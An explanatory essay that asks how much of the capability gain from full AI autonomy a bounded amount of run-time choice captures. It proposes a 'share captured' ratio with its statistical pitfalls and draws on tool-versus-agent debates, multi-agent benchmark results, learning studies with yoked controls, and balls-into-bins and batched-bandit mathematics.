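# How much of the capability benefit of full autonomy does a small amount of choice capture?

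## The question and the kinds of choice a system can be given

An AI system has agency to the extent that it chooses its next step at run time, based on what it has observed so far, and its designer did not fix that step beforehand. Some systems have very little agency and only pick the better of two drafts. A system with full autonomy chooses every step and every tool within its task and decides when to stop. Bounded choice is everything in between, where the designer limits the system's agency in advance to a set menu of options, a set number of decisions or one kind of decision.

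Giving a system more choice uses more computing time, makes its behaviour harder to test and allows its mistakes to do more damage. Designers accept these drawbacks because they expect better performance. Experiments are needed to measure how much of that improvement a small amount of choice would deliver, and the answer may differ between tasks.

Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned to write text by predicting the next word in very large amounts of existing text. Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts a system's output, such as an automatic test, another model or a person. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

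Agency differs from autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with two examples. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background, unsupervised, has low agency and high autonomy. A program with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The paper defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. That is not quite the same as run-time choice, but run-time choice can be separated from autonomy in the same way, since a script that files the same report every night is wholly autonomous and has no agency.

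Not everyone distinguishes these terms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four properties that make up agency, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, finds a similar mixing in measurement, since most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well a system performs but not how much help it needed. The phrase "full autonomy" is also slightly misleading, because it refers to control within the task, and a person may still set the task and check the result.

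### One assistant, six amounts of choice

Suppose a town puts its council records online with an assistant that answers questions from them. A resident asks when the council banned parking on Mill Street and whether the ban still stands. The designer could give the assistant any of the following.

- No choice. The software searches the archive for the resident's own words, hands the top five documents to a language model and prints the answer that the model writes. The wording depends on the documents, but the sequence of steps never does.
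- A pick among candidates. The model writes four answers from the same five documents, a verifier scores them, and the software prints the one with the highest score.
- Choice of queries. The model writes its own search terms and reads the results before it writes the next ones. A first search turns up a by-law of 1974. A second, for amendments to that by-law, turns up a repeal in 1991 that never mentions Mill Street, and which a search for the resident's words would have missed. The designer still fixes the number of searches at, say, three.
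- A decision when to stop. The assistant may search once for an easy question and nine times for a hard one, or report that the archive holds no answer.
- Choice of tools. Text search is now one option beside a catalogue of minutes by date and a reader for scanned maps.
- Control of the whole task. The model works in an agent loop, a repeated cycle in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it judges the question answered.

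An assistant with no choice is a fixed pipeline, a sequence of model and tool calls whose order the designer set in advance. The kinds of choice in the list seem to build on one another, but a designer can grant them separately. For instance, an assistant could work through a prepared list of queries, its only choice being whether to stop early.

### Width, frequency and scope

"A small amount of choice" is ambiguous because choice can be small along at least three dimensions. Width is the number of options at each decision, frequency is the number of decisions, and scope is what the decisions can affect.

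A system that chooses among *w* options (width) at each of *k* decisions (frequency) can follow *w<sup>k</sup>* different courses. Picking one of four drafts allows four courses, while picking one of four options at each of ten successive decisions allows 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576. This count overstates the variety, since many courses end in the same answer, but it shows that a narrow menu does not necessarily mean little agency. In the opposite case, a single free-text query, the system decides only once but has practically unlimited options.

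*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) provides a five-level scale that can be used for scope. At the lowest level, the system only reasons over text it is given. The next levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then writes that are easy to undo, such as a draft record, and finally writes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission. Safin and Balta call this a scale of agency, but it grades what the system can access and change. The town's assistant stays at the read-only level even when it controls the whole task and makes sixty decisions along the way. Safin and Balta also note that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A rule that a clerk must approve every change to the by-law register would therefore lower the assistant's autonomy without changing its scope.

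### Tools against agents

The question grew out of an argument about safety. In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer concerned about AI risk, discussed a two-line program by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program computes a prediction of what would follow from a hypothetical action, then prints it. Karnofsky saw no reason why a very intelligent system could not take this form, reporting predictions and never acting. Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried out the reply.

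Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the idea a public proposal to a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would score highest and summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then executes the action. He thought tools should be the "default picture" of advanced AI, since practically all software up to then could run that way.

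One objection to the proposal for AI that informs but does not act was that a system needs data to score its options, and collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool would take its existing data as fixed, with perhaps a safe, pre-set menu of simple actions for collecting more. People could widen the menu over time, dropping particular steps of human review once experience had shown that the process worked as intended. Choosing from such a menu is bounded choice, so the proposal already included a little agency. The question here is roughly how much capability one gives up by stopping there.

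*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) argues that restricting an AI to being a tool gives up a great deal of capability. Its economic argument is that users pay for results, not advice. Its more surprising argument is that an algorithm makes better inferences, even if its only product is an answer, when it can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and what to look up. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in the human games. Some of the choices listed above happen during training and others at run time, a difference the essay does not dwell on.

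Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can never do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. The proof is correct, but it compares only the best possible systems of each kind and doesn't show how large the difference is. It also assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploration to make up for its losses. An actual agent may not meet that condition, and then the extra freedom can make it worse.

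The same essay suggests two hypotheses about returns to agency. The first is that returns fall off quickly, so a minimal choice captures most of the benefit. This would hold if other tasks behave like the essay's queueing example, in which a customer who compares two randomly chosen queues and joins the shorter gets almost all the benefit of comparing more. The second is that one narrow choice might capture almost nothing on difficult tasks. Gwern expects that the gap between agents and tools probably grows as tasks get harder, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. For example, a collection of random robot-arm movements would contain practically no successful grips, because a grip takes a long run of well-judged movements. A learner that can try its best sequence so far, see what happens and try a variation has some chance of succeeding.

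The hypotheses conflict less than they appear to. In the queueing example, the width is small but the frequency is as high as it can be, because every customer who arrives gets a choice. The robot arm fails because the frequency is too low for anything it learns from one movement to affect the next. Returns may well diminish quickly as width increases and slowly as frequency increases, at least where each step depends on the one before.

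### The forklift reply and the record since

A different objection is that agency contributes little to capability. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compared language models to forklifts. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and the strength belongs to the combination of person and machine. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text supplies intelligence to whatever agent directs it, without being an agent itself. Barak estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation goes into this predictor, with a light "adapter" on top that makes it useful. Training mostly on prediction is also practical, he argued, because nobody can give a model trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward at each one.

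Barak's claim was about where the intelligence comes from. He did not deny that agents are useful, and said that he was not defending the position Gwern had attacked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI risk, objected in the comments on the post that training a model to accomplish difficult tasks produces understanding and agency together, and that a pure predictor is very easy to turn into an agent anyway. Barak's argument also has a gap, because a share of computation is not a share of performance, and the last 0.1 per cent of the computation could matter enormously.

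More than three years later, Tallinn's warning has held up best. His master program, which repeatedly queries a predictor and carries out its replies, is in outline the agent loop. Safin and Balta describe a general shift from static assistants to systems that plan and use tools this way. Karnofsky's picture has therefore not held up as a forecast of the default, although his pre-set menu has done better. Most AI agents are still not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents*, and Safin and Balta consider an agent that monitors sources unsupervised, with read-only access, workable even under strict regulation.

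The 99.9 per cent figure quickly became outdated. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord describes a massive shift from ever-larger text prediction (pretraining) to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of it. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, still judged spending on reinforcement learning to be small compared with spending on pretraining. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied, relays a disclosure by the software company Cursor that its Composer 1.5 model used more computation in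 reinforcement learning than in the pretraining of its base model, though this is a second-hand account of a single coding model.

Performance is the better test. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for comparing developers' models by how well they predict text before any reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the proposal, which is similar to the forklift view, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied on behalf of Anthropic, a rival developer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said that this measure, pretraining loss, is an excellent research tool but does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite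 measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower, 137 against 149.

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by SemiAnalysis, reports that o1 and o3 share their pretrained base with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which has a stronger base, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, while o3, which had further training on the old base, scored 22 points higher. The comparison is rough because all of these models had some training of both kinds, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining accounts for nearly all of the capability. SemiAnalysis also found that o1's training produced the largest gains in domains where a verifier can check the answer.

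All this favours Gwern's claim that learning by action improves inference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. The timing matches only loosely, because OpenAI did not release o1 until September. It is harder to tell from such records whether the gap between tools and agents widens with difficulty, because they combine the effects of training and run-time choice. The o1 model was trained differently from GPT-4o, and it also has more choice at run time because it can reason for longer about a hard question before answering. To measure the benefit of choice alone, an experimenter has to hold the model fixed and vary only what it may decide.

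## How to measure the share of the gain that bounded choice captures

A fair comparison needs three versions of one system: one with no choice, one with the bounded choice under study and one with full autonomy. Each version, or arm, uses the same model, the same tools and the same budget of time, money and tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). The arms differ only in who makes which decision, the designer beforehand or the system at run time. If *P* is an arm's average performance on a shared set of tasks, the share captured is

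*S* = (*P*<sub>bounded</sub> − *P*<sub>none</sub>) / (*P*<sub>full</sub> − *P*<sub>none</sub>)

The share is 0 when bounded choice does only as well as no choice, and 1 when it does as well as full autonomy. It falls below 0 if the system chooses badly enough to do worse than it would with no choice. It rises above 1 if full autonomy helps, but less than bounded choice does.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used the same formula for a different purpose in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they called it "performance gap recovered". They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels this closed. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Their experience is useful here because the ratio has the same weaknesses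 whatever it is used to measure.

Suppose the town tests its archive assistant on 400 questions that a clerk has already answered. The fixed pipeline gets 200 right, an assistant that writes its own three queries gets 320, and one that controls the whole task gets 360. The success rates are 50, 80 and 90 per cent, so *S* = (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 30/40, or 75 per cent.

### The same results on different scales

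That 75 per cent depends partly on using success rate as the measure. The table shows the same results using other measures, assuming that each question costs 6 cents in every arm.

| Measure | No choice | Bounded choice | Full autonomy | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Error rate | 50% | 20% | 10% | 75% |
| Logarithm of error percentage | 1.70 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 57% |
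| Cost per correct answer | 12.0 cents | 7.5 cents | 6.7 cents | 84% |
| Logarithm of cost per correct answer | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 80% |
| Chance of ten correct answers in a row | 0.1% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 31% |

Switching from success rate to error rate does not change *S*, because it only reverses the sign of both differences in the formula. Changing the unit or zero point does not change *S* either. Taking a logarithm or a reciprocal does, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. On a logarithmic error scale, halving the errors from 20 to 10 per cent counts as much as halving them from 40 to 20, so the last improvement from full autonomy counts for more.

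The right scale depends on what the results are worth. If every correct answer saves a clerk one phone call, the success rate is the natural measure. If a resident's application needs ten correct answers and one mistake ruins it, the last row is more accurate (assuming the questions are independent and equally hard), and the narrow choice captures less than a third of the gain. An experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish the three raw scores so others can recalculate.

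### When full autonomy adds little

The ratio becomes unstable when its denominator, the gain from full autonomy, is small. Suppose the town's pipeline had answered 352 of the 400 questions correctly, bounded choice 360 and full autonomy 364. The share would be 8/12, or 67 per cent, but five fewer correct answers in the full-autonomy arm would raise it to 8/7, or 114 per cent.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports one set of mathematics results in which the weak model scored 11.4 per cent and the ceiling 19.6. The gap is only 8.2 points, so each point of accuracy changes the recovered share by about 12 percentage points, and the shares range from 7 to 127 per cent across settings of the training method. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the recovered share as invalid whenever the weak model beats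 the ceiling. In one comparison on ethics questions, the weak model scored 89.4 per cent and the ceiling 86.5, so there was no gap to recover.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much the chance selection of questions could have changed *S*. The following procedure applies when all three arms have answered the same 400 questions.

1. Draw 400 questions at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all. Keep each question's three results together.
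2. Calculate the three averages and *S* from the questions drawn.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the values of *S*. The middle 95 per cent of them form the interval.

In the original example, if each arm correctly answered every question that the arms with less choice did, the interval runs from about 68 to 82 per cent. If each arm had answered a separate set of 400 questions, the interval would be about 63 to 87 per cent, which is a good reason to give every arm the same questions. Where a model's answers vary from run to run, the experimenter can run every question several times and average each question's results before drawing.

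Franz (2007) warns in *Ratios* that this ordinary bootstrap fails when the denominator is close to zero. As a rule of thumb, he says the denominator should be more than three times its standard error, which is roughly its typical chance variation. The good-pipeline example may well break this rule. If full autonomy corrected 26 of the pipeline's mistakes and made 14 new ones, the denominator, full autonomy's gain, would be 3 points with a standard error of 1.6, more than half its value.

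For such cases Franz recommends a method due to Fieller. It multiplies the gain of full autonomy by each candidate value of *S* and subtracts the result from the gain of bounded choice. If the remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the candidate stays in the confidence interval. The interval can be unbounded, as it would be here, and then the experiment provides little or no information about the share. Franz cites a theorem that any method which always gives finite limits can be overconfident to an arbitrary degree. Reporting only the experiments with finite intervals doesn't help either, because the stated confidence level no longer holds for them.

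### Equal budgets

Equal budgets are hard to arrange because tokens, time, money and steps do not rise and fall together. The best evidence on this comes from a related dispute over whether several copies of a model that debate or divide up a task outperform a single agent.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents, giving both the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Across three model families and five team designs, the single agent did as well as the team or better, unless something impaired its use of the material it was given. The paper concludes that extra computation and the way material is presented to the model better explain many of the reported gains from teams.

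The size of the budget matters too. In a re-analysis of those results, *PACE* (2026) finds that debating teams led by 7.7 points when the budget was 100 thinking tokens, but trailed by 1.2 points at 500 and by 2.3 to 3.5 points between 1,000 and 10,000. The lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence, since so small a budget cut the reasoning short on both sides. Still, a test at only that budget would have given the opposite result from tests at the larger ones.

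*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also compared systems using equal computation and found that well-configured teams were more efficient. Its largest gains from extra computation, about 9 points, came on harder tasks with 15 to 20 times the budget of a single chain of reasoning. It adds that researchers usually measure computation by counting arithmetic operations, which leaves out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, so two systems with equal computation may take different amounts of time to respond.

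To measure *S*, it seems best to match the arms on whichever resource is scarce for the user, record their use of other resources, and repeat the experiment at several budgets. A shared upper limit is better than a fixed quota, because a quota would force a system that could stop early to keep using the resource. The no-choice arm also needs a useful way to use its allowance, such as reading more documents.

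### Choosing the data and having the data

Even with equal budgets, choice can help in two ways. An assistant that writes its own queries may find better documents, and deciding what to look for may help it use what it finds. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012), a review of the field, describes how psychologists separate these effects with a yoked control. One learner chooses what to see, and a second receives the same examples in the same order without choosing them. Any advantage the yoked learner has over someone who saw random examples is the value of the data, and any further advantage the chooser has over the yoked learner is the value of choosing.

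Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, taught 180 students to tell which of two television channels an antenna would receive. The antennas were circles of varying size with a line through the middle at varying angles. The channel depended on one of these features for half of the students and on a combination of both for the other half. Within each half, one group designed the antennas whose channel they wanted to learn, a passive group saw antennas drawn at random from the two categories, and a yoked group saw the antennas that the first group had designed. Students trained in eight rounds of 16 antennas, and after each round they were tested on 32 antennas without feedback.

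The choosers were more accurate than both other groups for both kinds of rule. The yoked students did no better than the passive ones, so receiving the choosers' examples without choosing them had no measurable benefit. Choosers who designed antennas close to the true boundary between the channels tended to score higher, but the yoked students who received those examples did not. Under the one-feature rule, those yoked students were among the worst performers.

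A likely explanation is that people choose examples to test their own hypothesis, and someone with a different hypothesis learns less from them. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, call this a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias. In that later study, people who chose their examples learned one-feature rules better than people who received them, but did no better on two-feature rules. On those, people in both groups kept answering as if only one feature mattered.

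MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the work online. For one-feature rules, the choosers' advantage over passive learners was 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the 2014 study. Yoked learners again did worse than choosers on identical data. Choosers also did better on two-feature rules, as they had in 2010 but not in 2014, so the evidence on harder rules is mixed.

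*The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning* (Markant, 2016) let all 112 participants choose their examples and varied the pictures. With circles, people averaged 94 per cent on one-feature rules and 71 per cent on two-feature rules. With rectangles, whose height and width are easy to compare, the averages were 81 and 88 per cent respectively. The experiment had no passive group, so it does not measure the gain from choice, but it suggests that people who choose their examples succeed when the right kind of hypothesis comes readily to mind.

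Comparisons with yoked learners can exaggerate the value of choosing because, as Gureckis and Markant point out, a yoked learner may be distracted by the lack of control or slower to prepare for the next example. Choosing can also have negative value. *Word learning from a tablet app* describes a yoked study in which toddlers learned new words better when the app chose for them.

In a yoked control for the town's assistant, a second copy of the model receives the resident's question and the documents that the first copy found, but runs no searches. If it answers equally well, the benefit came from the documents, and a better fixed search might provide it without any choice. Both copies have the same background knowledge, which removes one difficulty of the human studies, but the second copy lacks the first one's reasoning about what to look for unless the experimenter supplies it. Researchers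 have applied the same control to reinforcement learners by training one on data that another collected.

### Workflow lift

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, show a practical way to hold everything except the workflow constant. They define workflow lift as the change in accuracy and cost when a multi-agent workflow replaces a single agent. All their systems used GPT-4.1 with the same tasks, tool interface, answer format, scoring and token accounting. Each run of the underlying agent could take at most 15 steps, plus 10 for a search helper. The workflows differed in the agents' roles, the tools each role could use, how the agents communicated and how the system combined their answers. The researchers ran each system three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks.

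| System | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which searches for better instructions to its agents, came out ahead overall. The averages combine very different results on different tasks. ChatEval, in which agents discuss an answer before settling on it, gained 22 points on a test of following instructions but scored 4 per cent on competition mathematics, where the single agent scored 49. On 371 school arithmetic problems, ChatEval's discussions turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6.

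Lift also depends on the model. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that involve searching the web and reading files, Jarvis with GPT-4.1 beat the single agent by 9 points and used 28 per cent fewer tokens. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B, Jarvis scored 5 points lower than the single agent. These were single runs of 165 tasks, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

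Workflow lift doesn't measure the share captured, because the single agent already chooses its own steps and so the experiment has no arm without choice. Several of the workflows also add stages that the designer fixed in advance. The budgets are unequal too, since the step limit applies to each run of the agent and a workflow may start many runs. A designer could calculate *S* by adding a fixed pipeline to the same framework and imposing a common token limit.

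### Errors and the direction of each

Several common flaws bias *S* in a predictable direction, provided that bounded choice truly scores between no choice and full autonomy. The table starts from the invented scores of 50, 80 and 90 per cent, which give a correct share of 75 per cent, and introduces one flaw at a time.

| Flaw | Distorted score | Share measured |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy gets a larger budget | Full autonomy rises to 94% | 68%, too low |
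| Bounded choice gets a larger budget | Bounded choice rises to 84% | 85%, too high |
| The no-choice pipeline is badly made | No choice falls to 30% | 83%, too high |
| The full-autonomy arm has a poor harness or an untrained model | Full autonomy falls to 84% | 88%, too high |
| The benchmark is near its ceiling and lacks the 40 questions that only full autonomy solved | All change, to 56%, 89% and 89% | 100%, too high |
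| The no-choice pipeline contains hidden designer knowledge | No choice rises to 60% | 67%, too low |

A bootstrap interval gives no warning of any of these, because it resamples results that already contain the flaw.

The harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits, may be the largest source of error. Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on the GAIA tasks inside Claude Code, a commercial harness. It got 66.7 per cent right using about 53,000 tokens per task, while their own single agent got 37.6 per cent right using 460,000. They treat this as an observation rather than a controlled comparison, because the execution limits and other conditions differed. Even so, a 29-point gap is a reason to doubt any estimate of full autonomy that rests on one homemade harness. Testing a model that has had no training in long sequences of actions will also understate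 the benefit of full autonomy.

Ceiling effects are easier to spot. On the school arithmetic benchmark, the single agent, EvoAgent and LLM-Debate work quite differently but all scored between 93 and 94.2 per cent. If the no-choice arm also scores in that range, the denominator is close to zero, and the estimated share could be too high or too low.

Designer knowledge is harder to see, because it looks like good engineering. Someone who builds a fixed pipeline for the town after reading the test questions will have it search the register of repeals every time, while the autonomous assistant has to discover that repeals matter. The same doubt applies to any pipeline tailored to one kind of job, such as Agentless, which repairs software in a fixed order of stages. A designer can also build this knowledge into a bounded system's menu by offering only the three tools that the benchmark needs,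 which makes the measured share too high. Building the pipeline and the menu on one set of tasks and testing them on another removes much of the problem, though a designer who knows the field well will always put some of that knowledge into both.

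## What mathematics says about the first few adaptive decisions

Mathematicians have calculated what extra choices are worth in problems much simpler than an archive search, where a poor harness or an untrained model can't affect the results. Their results concern policies, which are complete rules for what to do in every situation. A decision is adaptive if it can depend on the result of an earlier decision. The adaptivity gap of a problem is the worst-case ratio between the value of the best adaptive policy and that of the best policy fixed in advance.

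In some of these problems, a small amount of choice provides much of the benefit, while in others every extra round of decisions helps, including the last. These results all concern the best possible policies, so, like Gwern's proof about agents and tools, they show how much choice helps a system that uses it perfectly.

### Two bins instead of one

Gwern's queueing example belongs to a family of problems about balls and bins. Suppose we throw *n* balls (jobs, say) at random into *n* bins (servers). The fullest bin will hold about ln *n* / ln ln *n* balls, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we instead pick two bins at random for each ball and put it in the emptier one, the fullest bin will hold only about ln ln *n* / ln 2 balls.

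Azar, Broder and colleagues proved that if each ball goes into the emptiest of *d* random bins, the fullest bin holds ln ln *n* / ln *d* balls, give or take a constant. Ignoring small divisors, moving from one option to two reduces the main term from ln *n* to ln ln *n*. Moving from two options to four only halves it.

The second option matters so much because a ball can only land high up if both of its bins are already full to that height. Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman's *The Power of Two Random Choices* sketches the argument level by level. If a tenth of the bins hold at least three balls, a new ball has at most a one in a hundred chance of drawing two such bins and becoming the fourth ball in one. So at most about a hundredth of the bins reach four balls, a ten-thousandth reach five, and so on, with the fraction squaring at each level. With a single option the fraction shrinks much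 more slowly, by a factor of about five at one level, then six, then seven. A third option cubes the fraction instead of squaring it, which makes the decline faster but of the same kind.

Mitzenmacher (1997), in *Studying Balanced Allocations with Differential Equations*, turned this into exact predictions. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the fraction of bins with at least *i* balls, and let *t* be the number of balls thrown so far divided by *n*. For very large *n*,

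d*s<sub>i</sub>* / d*t* = *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub><sup>*d*</sup> − *s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*d*</sup>

The first term on the right is the chance that all *d* of a ball's bins hold at least *i* − 1 balls. The second subtracts the chance that they all already hold at least *i*, since another ball would not increase the number of bins with at least *i* balls. The table gives the solution for a million balls and a million bins. Its figures for a single option come from the usual Poisson calculation.

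| Bins that hold at least | One option | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ball | 632,000 | 761,600 | 823,100 |
| 2 balls | 264,000 | 229,500 | 176,500 |
| 3 balls | 80,300 | 8,900 | 510 |
| 4 balls | 19,000 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 balls | 3,660 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 balls | 594 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 balls | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Mitzenmacher's simulations agree closely. With two options, an average of 7 bins in a million held four balls, against a prediction of 6.

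*What if we tried Less Power?* (2023) describes the difference between one and two choices as massive and the difference between two and more as small. This is true of the formulas, but they describe ordinary sizes poorly because the constants they leave out are as large as the terms they keep. Park (2012), in *A Generalization of Multiple Choice Balls-into-Bins*, simulated 196,608 balls in as many bins, ten times per setting. In the table below, full choice means that every ball can inspect every bin, so each finds an empty one and no bin holds more than one ball. The shares use 8 as the result for one option and 3.5 for two.

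| Options per ball | Main term of the formula | Fullest bin in Park's simulations | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 7 to 9 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3 or 4 | 64% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 86% |
| All | – | 1 (by calculation) | 100% |

At realistic sizes, a second option captures most of the gain, but getting the rest takes quite a few more options. For a billion balls, *The power of two choices* (Har-Peled, 2024) gives a maximum of 13 with one option and 4 with two, a share of 75 per cent. The main terms alone would put the share for two options at about a third, roughly half its true size, and the limit would put it too high, at nearly all of the gain.

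A better rule for choosing among the same number of options would not help much. In *How Asymmetry Helps Load Balancing*, Vöcking improved slightly on the ordinary rule by dividing the bins into *d* groups, drawing one option from each, and breaking ties in favour of the leftmost group. With two options, this multiplies the main term of the maximum load by about 0.72. Vöcking also proved that no rule that places each ball in one of *d* random bins can beat this one by more than a constant, even if it uses the locations of all earlier balls, so any larger reduction requires more options per ball.

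### Choice for only some of the balls

Peres, Talwar and Wieder studied what happens when only some balls get a choice. Each ball gets a choice of two bins with probability β, and otherwise lands at random. *An Improved Drift Theorem for Balanced Allocations* (2023) summarises their bounds on the gap between the fullest bin and the average bin. Leaving out constant factors, the gap is at most (ln *n* + ln(1/β)) / β, and at least ln *n* / β when β is clearly below 1.

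Neither bound depends on the number of balls. When no ball has a choice, the gap keeps growing as more balls arrive. With 1,000 bins, it is roughly 100 balls after the first million and 320 after ten million. With any fixed β above zero, the gap stops growing because the balls that have a choice land in fuller bins less often than in emptier ones, which gradually corrects any excess. As *Balanced Allocations in Batches* (2022) points out, a small fraction of balls with two options is enough to stop the growth.

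A system that runs for a long time can therefore remain stable with only occasional choices. Its gap is larger, though, because it grows with ln *n* rather than ln ln *n*. *Balanced Allocations with Incomplete Information* (2021) recovers the smaller gap only when nearly every ball has two options. Occasional choice also does less in the short run. If half of Park's 196,608 balls had no choice, six of those balls would usually land in the same bin. Giving only the other half a choice would then bring less than half of the gain, since the maximum would fall from about 8 to no less than 6, compared with 3 or 4 when every ball has two options.

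Choice is more valuable when the system can use it where it is most needed. Park also simulated balls arriving in groups. In one version, the process draws 193 random bins for each group of 192 balls and, in effect, leaves out the fullest. This one spare bin per group reduces the maximum number of balls in any bin from between 7 and 9 to 5 or 6. Drawing 193 bins for each group of 128 balls, about one and a half per ball, reduces the maximum to 2, which is better than giving each ball two options of its own. In these simulations, the number of options matters less than whether the system can compare them across the whole group.

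### Revising a clinical trial

In the balls-and-bins problem, the number of options varies, but each ball's decision is a simple comparison. Batched bandit problems instead vary how often a policy may learn from its results. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) uses clinical trials as its main example. Each of *T* patients receives one of two treatments, and doctors want as many patients as possible to receive the better one. They cannot wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next, so they treat patients in *M* batches and revise the plan between batches.

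The usual measure is regret, the total benefit lost compared with giving everyone the better treatment. Perchet and colleagues found that with *T* patients treated in *M* batches, the worst-case regret grows as *T*<sup>1/(2−2<sup>1−*M*</sup>)</sup>. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of treatments. With no limit on the number of batches, the regret grows as the square root of *T*. For a million patients, ignoring constants, the formula gives these values for regret:

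| Batches | Revisions | Worst-case regret | Reduction captured, plain scale | Reduction captured, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 99.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 2,683 | 99.8% | 86% |
| 4 | 3 | 1,585 | 99.9% | 93% |
| No limit | After every patient | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The 10,000 for a single revision comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the first *b* of *T* patients are split evenly between the treatments, and everyone afterwards receives the treatment that did better. If one treatment is much worse, the loss in the first batch is proportional to *b*. If the treatments are close, the trial may pick the wrong one, because *b* patients are too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/√*b*. Each later patient then loses up to about that difference, for a total of up to about *T*/√*b*. The two losses are equal when *b*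 = *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, which is 10,000 when *T* is a million. The smallest difference a batch of that size can reliably detect is about 0.01, which over a million patients also adds up to a loss of 10,000.

A second revision lets the trial start with a smaller batch. The best plan is to check the results after about 2,700 patients and again after about 139,000, then commit. Large differences can be detected at the first check, before they do much harm, while small ones need the additional data available at the second. Adding more batches extends the same approach, and the number needed to come close to full adaptivity grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*.

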